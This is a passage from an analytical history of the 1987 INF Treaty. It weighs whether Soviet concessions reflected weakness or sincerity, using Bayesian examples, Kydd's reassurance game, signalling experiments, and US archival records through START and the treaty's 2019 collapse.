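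Warheads are a better measure of how much damage each side could do, and they make the exchange look even more unequal. The American estimate comes from *‘Even chance for strategic missile pact’*, a September 1987 news report in Papers Past. But each side could keep its warheads, and Gassert and colleagues cite a 1990 report that the Americans were about to send Pershing II warheads back to Europe, rebuilt as bombs. A warhead count therefore shows only how many warheads were removed from a particular kind of missile, though supporters of both governments liked to suggest it showed more.

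Neither country gave up much of its total arsenal. About 97 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons remained, and each superpower could still destroy the other. By this measure, the treaty is weak evidence that Soviet aims had changed or that Moscow was desperate, because a government could lose so small a share and still keep every important option. However, the share of weapons removed is a poor measure of how useful they were, since a few Pershing IIs worried Moscow more than thousands of warheads based in the United States.

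The threat the treaty removed best explains why Gorbachev wanted it. He gave up missiles that could not reach most of the United States in exchange for the removal of American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union within minutes. A Soviet leader with traditional aims could have seen the sense in this trade, even without an economic collapse or a change of heart. This explanation accounts well for giving up the SS-20s in Europe but less well for giving up the missiles in Asia, which were useful against China. Keeping the missiles in Asia, however, would have let the United States put 100 warheads in Alaska.

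Prestige is the hardest factor to judge. Soviet officers felt humiliated, yet Towle observed that the public saw Gorbachev as the great peacemaker rather than Reagan, who had made the proposal. Gorbachev wanted to win over Western Europe, and that reputation may have been worth giving up many missiles.

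## Can an observer tell weakness from sincerity? Models and experiments

A Soviet leader with traditional aims might have signed the INF Treaty because it was a good bargain, and a desperate one because he had no choice. Gorbachev's signature is therefore evidence of good intentions only to the extent that a hostile leader in his position would have refused to sign. Observers in 1987 could only guess what such a leader would have done.

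### What one concession should do to a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on that guess. If S means that the rival is sincere, H that it is hostile and C that it concedes, then

P(S | C) = P(S) × P(C | S) ÷ [P(S) × P(C | S) + P(H) × P(C | H)]

Suppose an observer thinks a rival has a 0.3 chance of being sincere and that a sincere state would concede with probability 0.8. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) A strong hostile state can hold out, so suppose it would concede with probability 0.1. Among 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be sincere, and 240 of those would concede. Of the 700 hostile ones, 70 would concede. An observer who sees a concession should therefore put the chance of sincerity at 240 in 310, or about 0.77.

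If the hostile state is weak, it may concede with probability 0.6. Then 420 of the 700 hostile rivals would concede, and the chance that a rival who concedes is sincere is 240 in 660, or about 0.36. The observer has learned very little, even though the rival has given up the same missiles. Attractive terms have a similar effect even if the rival is strong. If a strong hostile state would accept them half the time, the observer's belief that the rival is sincere rises only to about 0.41.

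Often the observer does not know whether the rival is weak. Suppose the observer considers weakness and strength equally likely, and weakness is independent of sincerity. A concession then raises the estimated probability that the rival is sincere from 0.3 to 0.49, and that it is weak from 0.5 to 0.68. Americans who thought Moscow was exhausted and those who thought it had changed could therefore both reasonably have become more confident after the same treaty.

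Further evidence helps most if a weak hostile state would have been reluctant to provide it. Moscow's offer of more inspection than Washington wanted may have been such evidence. If a sincere state would make this offer with probability 0.5 and a weak hostile one with probability 0.1, the offer would raise the belief that Moscow was sincere from 0.36 to 0.74. That calculation treats the missile cuts and the inspection offer as independent evidence. A government that had set out to deceive might well have offered both, in which case the inspection offer would raise the belief by less.

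Much of the historical argument about INF is about how likely a hostile Soviet government would have been to concede. The Soviet conservatives whom Brooks and Wohlforth studied are the closest match to such a government in the records. Their support for the general retreat suggests that a hostile government was likely to concede, but their objections to giving up the SS-23 suggest that it was less likely to make that concession.

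### Kydd's reassurance game

The Bayes example takes the probabilities as given, whereas Andrew Kydd's model derives them from what each kind of state stands to gain and lose. Kydd set out the theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which discusses Gorbachev as a case, and developed it in a book five years later. Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) gives a simple version with numbers.

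Two states must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Each is either benign or hostile. Each knows its own type but can only estimate the probability that the other is benign, which Kydd calls trust.

| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
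| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Both types suffer equally when the other side exploits them, but a benign state would rather return a rival's cooperation, while a hostile one would rather take advantage of it. A hostile state therefore does best to defect if the two sides meet only once. A benign state should cooperate only if its trust is at least 0.5, because at that point the chance of gaining 1 by cooperating balances the chance of losing 1. The observer in the Bayes example would cooperate with a belief of 0.77 but not 0.36.

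If trust starts at 0.3, two benign states that meet once will both defect, although both would prefer to cooperate. This is the security dilemma, in which states that mean each other no harm end up in conflict because neither can be sure of the other.

Kydd's solution is to have the two states meet twice, with the first-round payoffs multiplied by a number, α, that can make the stakes smaller or larger. Suppose that each side's trust is 0.3. If only benign states cooperate in the first round, two that do so will recognize each other and can cooperate in the second, for a payoff of 2. A benign state has a 0.3 chance of meeting another, so this prospect is worth 0.6 on average. To get it, the state must cooperate in the first round, which earns it α more than defecting if the other state is benign and α less if the other is hostile, an average loss of 0.4α. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile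 as long as α is below 1.5.

A hostile state can pretend to be benign by cooperating in the first round and then exploiting the other state in the second. It too has a 0.3 chance of gaining 2, so its expected gain from pretending is also 0.6. But a hostile state loses the full α by cooperating in the first round, whatever the other state does, so pretending leaves it worse off if α is above 0.6.

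When α lies between 0.6 and 1.5, benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so each side learns which type the other is. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. Below 0.6, the signal carries so little risk that hostile states will sometimes send it to deceive. Even benign states will not send it above 1.5, because it is too dangerous. The signal works between those limits because, as Kydd puts it, trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

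The range becomes lower and narrower as trust falls. With trust at 0.1, α must lie between 0.2 and 0.25. But the range never disappears, and Kydd concluded that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This directly challenged offensive realists, scholars who hold that governments can never be confident about each other's intentions and must assume the worst. They argue that signals will nearly always be either too safe to be convincing or too risky to send.

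Kydd's conclusion depends on the side sending the signal being able to choose the stakes. If the first issue to come up is as important as the second (α = 1), no signal can work when trust is below 0.25. Gorbachev could not choose freely, because the missiles in Europe were already in dispute when he took office and the United States had set the terms.

### Kydd's reading of Gorbachev

*Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) describes how Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War. Kydd used newspaper editorials and statements by political leaders, commentators and analysts to trace how American opinion of Soviet motives changed. Gorbachev's offers in 1985 to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles had little effect, because they required little sacrifice from Moscow and exposed it to little risk. Opinion shifted after Moscow made greater sacrifices.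 Kydd considered the most important to be its acceptance of the zero option, its withdrawal from Afghanistan, its unilateral cuts in conventional forces and its acceptance of the revolutions in Eastern Europe. Kydd found this shift across a wide range of opinion, from the liberal left to Reagan and Shultz.

The INF Treaty fits one side of Kydd's range quite well. A benign Soviet government could accept the risk, since it kept almost all its nuclear weapons and the Americans could not have used the treaty to destroy it. It is much less clear whether the Soviet concessions were large enough to deter a hostile government from signing, because such a government would also have welcomed the removal of the Pershing IIs. The troop cuts and the acceptance of the revolutions are easier to classify, because they would have deprived a hostile government of much of its means of dominating Europe.

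Kydd's historical evidence shows that Americans came to trust Gorbachev after his costly actions, but not that they were right to, or that the INF Treaty would have persuaded them without the actions that followed. The model has several equilibria, including one in which everyone defects in both rounds, so almost any course of events fits one of them. Its players can only cooperate or defect, while Gorbachev could adjust an offer in many ways, for example by adding inspections. Most importantly for the dispute about INF, the game includes benign and hostile states but no weak ones.

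### Temporary and lasting weakness

The model can represent weakness as a reduction in what a hostile state gains by exploiting others. Suppose weakness lowers this gain from 2 to 1.2, again an invented number. The table shows how large the first-round stakes must then be before pretending is no longer worthwhile, if trust is still 0.3.

| Hostile state's position | Smallest α at which pretence stops paying |
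|---|---|
| Strong in both rounds | 0.60 |
| Weak at first, strong later | 0.79 |
| Weak in both rounds | 0.47 |
| Strong at first, weak later | 0.36 |

A hostile state that is weak now but expects to recover is the most dangerous to trust. It gives up little by behaving well today and can expect to gain a lot by behaving badly later, so a state in this position must make a larger concession to prove good intentions. A hostile state in permanent decline has less reason to pretend, because it will be too weak to exploit the trust it wins. A hostile state so weak that it gained more from cooperating with others than from exploiting them would behave like a benign state for as long as the weakness lasted.

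Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state's good behaviour under constraint reveals little about how it will behave later, when other states constrain it less. Yoder still thinks reassurance is possible, and a 2020 article by Yoder and Kyle Haynes describes earlier models in which benign states can find credible signals while the balance of power is shifting. But Yoder now argues that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve, meaning willingness to fight. A state that is growing stronger will be more willing to fight in future, which makes its threats more credible and its assurances less so.

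On this logic, a declining state's concessions should be fairly credible if its leaders expect the decline to continue. Historians know that the Soviet Union was declining, but until about 1988 Gorbachev seems to have believed that his reforms would revive the economy. A hostile leader with the same hopes would have seen his country as weak at first and strong later, and would have had good reason to buy time with a treaty. Americans who feared this in 1987 were making a sensible argument, although the Soviet economy did not recover. To tell weakness from sincerity, an observer therefore needs to know both how weak the rival is and whether it expects to stay weak.

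Yoder identifies two further obstacles to reassurance. Many cooperative signals make the sender less secure, so even well-meaning governments hesitate to send them, which makes these governments harder to distinguish from hostile ones. The receiver may also misjudge which of its interests a signal concerns. Hostile states have an incentive to present their cooperative acts as evidence about the issues the receiver cares about most, and their uncooperative acts as concerning only minor ones. Moscow's withdrawal of missiles from Europe could have meant that it no longer wanted to intimidate Western Europe, or only that it had found a better way to divide NATO, and an observer could not tell which from the withdrawal alone.

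### Reforms at home as signals

Domestic reform can avoid some of these difficulties. Between 1985 and 1987 Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, eased the restrictions on emigration by Soviet Jews and began to allow more open debate. These steps increased Western trust without removing any weapons or leaving the Soviet Union more exposed to an American attack. A government that cuts its missiles has to worry about whether its rival will do the same, but most of the consequences of freeing a dissident do not depend on what the rival does.

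A recent extension of Kydd's approach measures this independence with a number, β, between 0 and 1. When β is 0, the payoff from the first choice depends on the rival's response as much as in the ordinary game, and this dependence disappears when β reaches 1. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, k is the loss from being cheated, and L is a benign state's payoff from cheating. If β is greater than k ÷ (1 + k − L) for both states, benign states can begin to build trust even when each is almost certain that the other is hostile. For example, if k is 0.9 and L is −0.1, β has to be more than 0.45.

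One side can also start alone. If its choices are largely independent and it already has some trust in the other side, it may take a first step that it knows will bring no reward, because that step can win cooperation later. This describes Gorbachev's position better than a game in which both states move together, since the United States had no comparable reforms to offer him.

Domestic reforms are useful evidence only if the governments that choose them also tend to want cooperation abroad, and the two are often only weakly related. During the Cold War, Washington came to trust some dictators more after they had crushed local Communists, because it wanted to know which side they were on, not how liberal they were.

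Weakness also explains some reforms better than others. A hostile Soviet leader with a failing economy would have tried to repair it, so economic reform was weak evidence about Gorbachev's foreign policy. Such a leader would have had much less reason to let Andrei Sakharov return from exile and speak in public. Unlike the missile cuts, Sakharov's return was not forced on Gorbachev by the Pershing IIs, though he may have hoped it would please Western opinion.

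### The game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. In 18 sessions the participants played the two-round game between 24 and 43 times, which produced 8,046 observations. For each game, the researchers paired players at random and assigned each a type, benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round they could earn up to a dollar. The first-round stakes ranged from one fifth of that amount to double it. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right.

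The basic mechanism worked, in that both types cooperated less as the first-round stakes rose, but hostile players stopped sooner. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Since about half of all players were benign, cooperation was less than one and a half times as likely to come from a benign player as from a hostile one at the lowest stakes, and between five and six times as likely at the highest. The invented figures in the Bayes example are of the same order, with cooperation eight times as likely from a sincere state as from a strong hostile one, but only a third more likely than from a weak hostile one. Players also noticed the difference, and their trust rose more when a partner had cooperated at higher stakes.

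Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high, as Kydd had argued. In theory, perfectly rational benign pairs should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, but the actual rate, averaged over all levels of trust, never went much above 40 per cent. Initial trust mattered far more than Kydd had suggested. When trust began at two thirds, the cooperation rate peaked at 54 per cent. When it began at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at moderate stakes.

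Many players were too suspicious. Benign players defected in the first round 43.4 per cent of the time when cooperation was the better choice. In one such condition they could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating and 65 cents by defecting. The players who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation. Their trust rose by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among those who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, while the cooperators did so 79 per cent of the time. They did not improve with practice.

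Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. Because only some participants in the laboratory assumed the worst, they suggest that doing so is a trait of particular people rather than something international politics forces on every government. If they are right, whether a rival state believes a concession is sincere depends partly on who is in office there.

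The experiment does not show whether people can distinguish weakness from sincerity, because none of the hostile players was weak. The players also knew exactly what each type stood to gain and how likely a partner was to be benign, whereas observers of Gorbachev had to estimate both. Since the players made many mistakes even with that information, the experiment probably overstates how well observers read a rival's concessions.

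### Who makes the offer and who hears it

People also judge an offer by its source. In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. They attributed the plan to Reagan, to unnamed policy analysts or to Gorbachev. Of those told it was Reagan's, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80 per cent of those told it was the analysts' and 44 per cent of those told it was Gorbachev's. Valuing an offer less because a rival makes it is called reactive devaluation, and is the subject of Ross's (1995) chapter *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

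The respondents were not necessarily irrational. A rival that knows its own forces better than anyone else will tend to propose terms that suit it, so the source of a plan is some evidence about its contents. Henry Kissinger's suspicion of the unequal cuts rested on similar reasoning. But a person who discounts every proposal because the rival made it, or every agreement because the rival accepted it, can never recognize a good one. The terms in 1987 were largely American, which should have reduced the problem, but some American critics came to distrust the zero option once Gorbachev had agreed to it.

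Later work found the same effect elsewhere. Ifat Maoz, Ross and two colleagues reported in 2002 that Israelis rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower when told Palestinians had written it. Hawkish participants also thought a proposal was worse for their side if they believed a dovish Israeli government had made it. In a study at Stanford during apartheid, students valued a plan for the university to sell its South African investments more highly while it was hypothetical than after the university had announced it. A rival may therefore lose interest in a concession it has long demanded once it receives it.

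In Walsh's account, hawks and doves begin with different beliefs about a rival, and a consistent run of costly signals should bring them closer together. Bayes' rule supports this as long as they agree on what each signal means. Suppose a hawk initially puts the probability that the rival is sincere at 0.05, and a sincere state is eight times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession. One such concession raises the probability to 0.30, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.77, the level that the observer who started at 0.3 reached after one concession.

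But hawks and doves may disagree about what a signal means. If a hawk thinks a hostile state would have conceded with probability 0.6 and a dove thinks 0.1, the same concession can leave them further apart than before, even if both follow Bayes' rule. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, found a pattern of this kind in survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of people who had needed the least reassurance, so the signals divided opinion. Walsh adds that politicians may disagree because they want different things. More evidence about the rival does not resolve a dispute over who should pay for a new policy or benefit from it.

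Students and pedestrians are imperfect substitutes for the officials who had to judge Gorbachev. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials are probably more experienced and more rational than students, so if the basic mechanism works among students, it should work among officials too. By the same reasoning, officials might cooperate more often than the students did, so the low rates of cooperation are less reliable than the finding about the mechanism. But they also cite a 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, which found that military officers and students made decisions in clearly different ways. The officers were more reluctant to do nothing and gathered less information before choosing.

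Officials also work under conditions that neither kind of experiment reproduces. They have intelligence reports and months to ask a rival for more, but they must answer to colleagues and allies and may have a career of public warnings to defend. Some of these conditions should make them better judges than pedestrians answering a questionnaire, and others may make them more stubborn. The 1986 survey is a better guide to American voters, whose support a treaty with Moscow would need, than to the people negotiating it.

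## What Washington believed and gave in return

On 28 February 1987, the day Gorbachev announced that he would settle INF separately, Paul Nitze discussed the offer in Geneva with the chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, Nitze called it "a constructive move" and said it should lead to faster progress on strategic weapons and on defence and space. He did not speculate about why Moscow had made it.

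Vorontsov said Moscow could not tell whether Reagan really meant to violate the ABM Treaty or was talking about deploying SDI early only to apply pressure. Moscow also questioned American good faith in its written offer. The Americans had said more than once that an INF agreement would be easy once Moscow took it out of the package, and Moscow wrote that they now had a chance "to prove it by deeds".

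Nitze also suggested that both sides scrap the 100 warheads each was to keep. He did so almost five months before Gorbachev publicly gave up the Soviet ones. Vorontsov remarked that this would please the Chinese. Nitze asked whether that would be so bad, and Vorontsov said maybe not.

Vorontsov was less relaxed about START. He objected that the Americans called their proposed limits equal, but only the Soviet Union exceeded some of them, so only the Soviet Union would have to cut. Nitze replied that the two sides' positions did not have to stay unequal just because they had started that way. Nitze and Kvitsinsky had had the same argument over INF, and Vorontsov's objection would apply to much of what Washington later asked for.

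### What officials made of the concessions

In March 1987 Robert Gates, then acting director of central intelligence, sent senior officials a CIA paper. Reagan wrote on it, "So let's take advantage of this eagerness to put something over on us." *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989*, a State Department volume of declassified records, prints the remark. The joke is slight evidence of what Reagan believed, but it suggests that he could suspect a trick and still want to negotiate. In a speech on 10 April, he summed up relations with Moscow as "proceeding" and saw no great cause for excitement or alarm.

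Reagan's advisers disagreed about how to deal with Moscow. According to the State Department's *Preface* to the same volume, Shultz and Weinberger clashed over it until Weinberger resigned that November. Gates was sceptical of the administration's whole approach. In April Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, had praised that approach to Reagan because it "can deal with positive as well as negative developments in Soviet behavior". The administration could therefore negotiate without first agreeing on what Gorbachev wanted.

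By September 1987 the CIA had a fairly full account of Gorbachev's motives. Its paper *Gorbachev's Current Summit Calculations* (1987) predicted that he would welcome a summit that completed the INF agreement because it would vindicate his policy towards the United States, improve his image abroad and, above all, help his programme at home. He probably also thought that an agreement with a conservative president would provide a basis for further agreements. Any of these motives would have been consistent with weakness, sincerity or shrewd bargaining.

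Gates was much more suspicious. In a memorandum of 24 November, published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that Gorbachev was using INF to trade "a modest military capability" for a significant political gain. He thought the Soviet reforms were a breathing space before a further increase in Soviet power, and that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages. State Department records show that Colin Powell, who had just succeeded Carlucci, recommended that Reagan read the memorandum before the summit, and that Reagan approved.

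The National Security Archive judges that Gates got Gorbachev "almost completely wrong". That is fair on the whole, but Gates did correctly predict that Gorbachev would offer cuts in conventional forces, possibly unilateral ones. Gorbachev announced such cuts a year later. Gates, however, expected them to be another attempt to divide NATO. On that assumption, the more Gorbachev conceded, the bigger the manoeuvre Gates would suspect, so it is hard to see what Gorbachev could have given up to change Gates's mind.

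Other officials were wary but not hostile. A White House paper written before the summit, now in the Reagan Library, described Gorbachev as "playing for the longer haul" and warned that he might hide his more demanding positions until 1988. The State Department's intelligence bureau judged him more accurately than Gates did, but failed to predict the offers he made in Washington on Central America and conventional forces.

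### Approving the treaty without trusting Moscow

In a Washington Post poll published a week after the signing, 65 per cent of Americans had a favourable impression of Gorbachev and 61 per cent of Reagan, whose approval rating had risen from 50 to 58 per cent. US government polls in Europe found that people viewed Gorbachev more favourably than Reagan, with figures ranging from 51 per cent in France to 83 per cent in Britain. But people could like Gorbachev for his reforms and still think that his government was dangerous or that the treaty was a mistake.

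The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, but the margin is poor evidence that senators trusted Moscow. Even Nixon, Kissinger and Scowcroft had wanted the Senate to approve it, and senators who expected Moscow to cheat could vote for a treaty with so many inspections. Some senators also distrusted their own government. Reagan's officials had tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to make room for SDI, so the Senate attached a condition that no president could reinterpret the INF Treaty without going back to Congress.

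A few days after the vote, a reporter in Moscow's Red Square asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an "evil empire". Reagan answered that he had been talking about "another time, another era". Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, treat this as the high point of a process that began with the two leaders establishing personal trust. They also report that Gorbachev had urged Reagan through private channels in March to make such a statement. Reagan was therefore doing Gorbachev a favour, though he could still have meant what he said. He is unlikely to have done it for a leader he thought was deceiving him.

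In *The End of the Cold War*, Rosato (2021) argues that the two governments never came close to trusting each other, even in the last two years of the Cold War. He examines what decision makers wrote about the early Soviet initiatives, the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts, and finds them "acutely uncertain" about each other's intentions in every case. In his account, only the United States kept competing for security in those last two years, because the Soviet Union could no longer afford to.

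The documents of 1987 mostly support Rosato. Vorontsov's questions in Geneva, Gates's memorandum and Reagan's note on the CIA paper are what one would expect from governments that did not trust each other. Reagan's change of heart in Red Square is harder for Rosato to explain, but it does not show that the rest of the government changed its mind. Much also depends on how much confidence one requires. Someone who goes from thinking a rival is probably hostile to thinking it probably is not has learned a great deal, but may still be too unsure to disarm. Rosato and Kydd can both be right, because Rosato asks whether officials became confident, while Kydd's history shows that American opinion shifted.

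### Why Washington believed some signals

Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation based on American archives, asks why officials believe some reassuring signals and dismiss others that require just as much sacrifice. He argues that they look at what the leader sending the signal personally risks. A leader who defies the army or other powerful groups at home cannot easily shift the consequences of failure onto someone else, so other governments take the signal seriously.

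Bowen tested this on nine Soviet signals between 1955 and 1988 and found that American officials read five of them correctly. For example, they misread the Soviet troop reductions of 1956 as a sign of weakness because they thought conditions at home had forced Moscow to make them. They read the cuts of 1960 correctly because they knew Khrushchev was confronting his generals.

The theory may explain why the INF Treaty, which is not one of the nine cases, persuaded fewer officials than it might have. Gorbachev took his greatest domestic political risk over the SS-23, but Washington could see the missiles he gave up much more easily than his quarrel with his generals.

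Bowen's last case is Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut half a million men from the Soviet forces, including 240,000 from Eastern Europe. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told senators that if his analysts had predicted this a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". They had already struggled to get a hearing for a possible cut of 50,000 to 60,000.

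American officials recognized that the cuts were meant to reassure, and knew Gorbachev was taking a political risk. But George Bush, who became president in January 1989, and his national security adviser, Scowcroft, did not conclude that Soviet aims had changed. Two days after the inauguration, Scowcroft said that Gorbachev was interested in "making trouble within the Western alliance" and had chosen a peace offensive as the best way to do it. Bush paused the talks to review American policy.

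Bowen counts this as a correct reading of the signal, which is generous, because a signal of good intentions achieves little if the other side understands it and still doubts the intentions. But he explains the doubt well. Officials worried that Gorbachev had offended so many powerful people that they might overthrow him and reverse his policies. Angering his generals could show that he was sincere, but it also made him seem less likely to stay in power.

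### What Moscow wanted after INF

Gorbachev had untied the package to get a treaty on strategic weapons, and he still wanted one that included limits on SDI. He also wanted both alliances to cut their conventional forces. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the INF Treaty was all Moscow salvaged from the abolition plan of January 1986.

The American position began to harden only weeks after Gorbachev's concessions of April 1987. On 7 May Reagan signed instructions for the Geneva talks under which both countries would promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for seven years, rather than the ten discussed at Reykjavik. The instructions also called for sublimits, which are ceilings on particular kinds of strategic weapon within the overall total. The Archive describes this as a move backwards from Reykjavik. That is true of the seven years, but Washington had already proposed sublimits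 in September 1986 and had loosened some of them after the summit, raising the ceiling on ballistic missile warheads from 4,500 to 4,800.

In September Reagan again sided with Weinberger against changing the American positions on START and SDI, but overruled him on keeping some INF missiles with conventional warheads. In October Gorbachev complained to Shultz of being squeezed, called Shultz's position "foggy" and doubted that Washington supported his reforms. Under a November directive, the summit "must in no way complicate" the defence budget or SDI. Another directive, issued just before the summit, set the goal of getting Moscow's explicit approval for tests in space and later deployment, which Gorbachev had repeatedly refused to give.

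The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* said that Moscow knew it could not get a ban on strategic defences and was trying to use the ABM Treaty to delay them. It also said that Moscow wanted at least a framework agreement under Reagan, which might make it more flexible about linking that agreement to strategic defences. Officials who read this had a reason to wait rather than trade for a concession that Moscow might soon make anyway. At the summit, Carlucci, who had moved to the Pentagon, told Akhromeyev that Congress would never ratify a strategic treaty, however good, if people said it undermined SDI.

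Gorbachev still came home pleased. He told the Politburo that the Washington summit had been "bigger than Geneva or Reykjavik" for mutual understanding, and the State Department told American diplomats that it had taken strategic arms "a gigantic step forward". But Reagan left office without a START treaty. Hunt and Reynolds write that a backlash against the INF Treaty among the military in both capitals slowed the strategic talks. If they are right, Yakovlev's plan was partly self-defeating, because the agreement meant to open the way to START also strengthened the opposition to it.

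Gorbachev raised conventional forces at both the Washington and Moscow summits. In Moscow he mentioned a Warsaw Pact proposal for each side to withdraw 500,000 troops. Just over six months later he announced a cut of that size in his own forces without asking for anything in return.

### The terms of START

Bush and Gorbachev signed the START treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, though bombers could carry more warheads than the treaty counted. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025) compares the terms with what each government had wanted when talks resumed in 1985.

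| Issue | What Moscow wanted in 1985 | What the treaty provided | Cameron's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | New limits as a condition of any treaty | No new limits | American win |
| Heavy land-based missiles | No special restrictions | A cut from 308 to 154 | American win |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | A ban on ranges above 600 km | A separate pledge to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones, without inspection | Compromise that favoured the United States |
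| Air-launched cruise missiles | A ban on ranges above 600 km | Permission, with lenient counting | American win |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | Permission | Permission for up to 1,100 warheads | Soviet win |

The heavy missile was the SS-18, which carried ten warheads, and the United States had nothing like it. Soviet analysts complained that the American sublimits would require the expensive destruction of Soviet strategic forces "while not impacting the American structure in any way". The Americans privately agreed, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

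The counting rules also favoured the United States, though less visibly. A B-52 bomber could carry 20 long-range cruise missiles but counted as carrying 10, so 150 B-52s could carry 3,000 missiles while using only 1,500 of the 6,000-warhead limit. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead, whatever it carried. The rules similarly undercounted Soviet bombers' weapons, but Moscow did not expect to build enough missiles to benefit fully. By a Soviet estimate, the treaty would let the United States deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380. Crowe said he was not sure he could explain why Moscow had agreed to the bomber rule.

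Washington justified its demands on the grounds of strategic stability, a condition in which neither side has much reason to strike first. American officials argued that heavy missiles in fixed silos were uniquely dangerous because they were powerful enough to destroy the other side's missiles but also vulnerable, so a government might fire them early. Cameron accepts that this was a good reason to cut the SS-18 but objects that Washington applied the idea selectively, leaving its own increasingly accurate submarine missiles and cruise missiles much less restricted.

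His table is a rough measure, because it compares the outcome with opening bids, and a government can open with more than it expects to get. Moscow, for example, may never have expected to ban all long-range cruise missiles. The one Soviet win is also less impressive than it looks, because the United States was planning mobile missiles of its own and Nitze had warned Reagan that nobody would take a proposal to ban them seriously. Still, Moscow clearly conceded more, and Gorbachev knew it. He told Secretary of State James Baker that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his own.

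### Did concessions invite further demands?

The record partly supports the Soviet officers who feared that each concession would lead to another. By November 1987 most of Reagan's arms control advisers were ready to permit mobile missiles, but the administration held out for Soviet concessions on other issues and did not change its position until March 1988. Its seven-year offer and its goals for SDI on the eve of the summit were tougher than what the Americans had discussed at Reykjavik.

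More often, though, the Americans kept their existing demands and Moscow moved toward them. At the Washington summit the Soviets accepted a ceiling of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads, 100 above the American figure. In September 1989 they separated START from the dispute over space weapons and asked in return for talks on which SDI activities the ABM Treaty allowed. Washington refused, and Moscow had to settle for a unilateral statement that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

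The Americans did concede something. They agreed to count ten cruise missiles on each bomber, up from the six they had first proposed. Much larger concessions would have been surprising, because a government that expects its rival to concede anyway will usually wait, whether it thinks the rival is weak or sincere.

These concessions, too, may have been less of a sacrifice than they seem. Gorbachev believed that an advantage in strategic weapons meant nothing while each side could destroy the other. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry wanted to rely less on vulnerable heavy missiles, and for a time the air force supported lenient rules for bombers because it hoped to get new ones. The United States never deployed the space weapons that Gorbachev had feared. But by 1991 he was negotiating from real need. Cameron attributes Gorbachev's haste to finish the treaty that summer to his hope for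 Western aid. The argument that weakness drove Soviet concessions is therefore much stronger for START in 1991 than for INF in 1987.

In September 1989 a Bush administration directive, quoted by Bowen, set a standard for proof of Soviet intentions. It called for fundamental changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could reverse only "at great cost, economically and politically". The standard was sensible because it would have protected the United States even if someone replaced Gorbachev. The destruction of the INF missiles met it in part, and the troop withdrawals, which American intelligence confirmed were going ahead that October, met more of it. But officials had not set the standard in advance. In 1987 critics had asked for conventional cuts as proof of Soviet intentions, and when large cuts came, some intelligence analysts saw them as a way to modernize the Soviet army.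 When a government doesn't decide beforehand what it will accept as proof, its officials can always find an innocent or a sinister explanation afterwards.

Bush's doubts faded after he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989 and became convinced that Moscow would not use force to stop the changes in Eastern Europe. That restraint was the best evidence of Soviet good intentions, but Bowen adds that by then the Soviet Union was in no position to resist the changes.

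### The end of the treaty

In October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty, which it had accused Russia of violating since 2014. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the missiles it denied to the United States. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles unless the Americans did so first, but NATO governments dismissed the promise because they believed that Russia had already deployed them. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by Putin's promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

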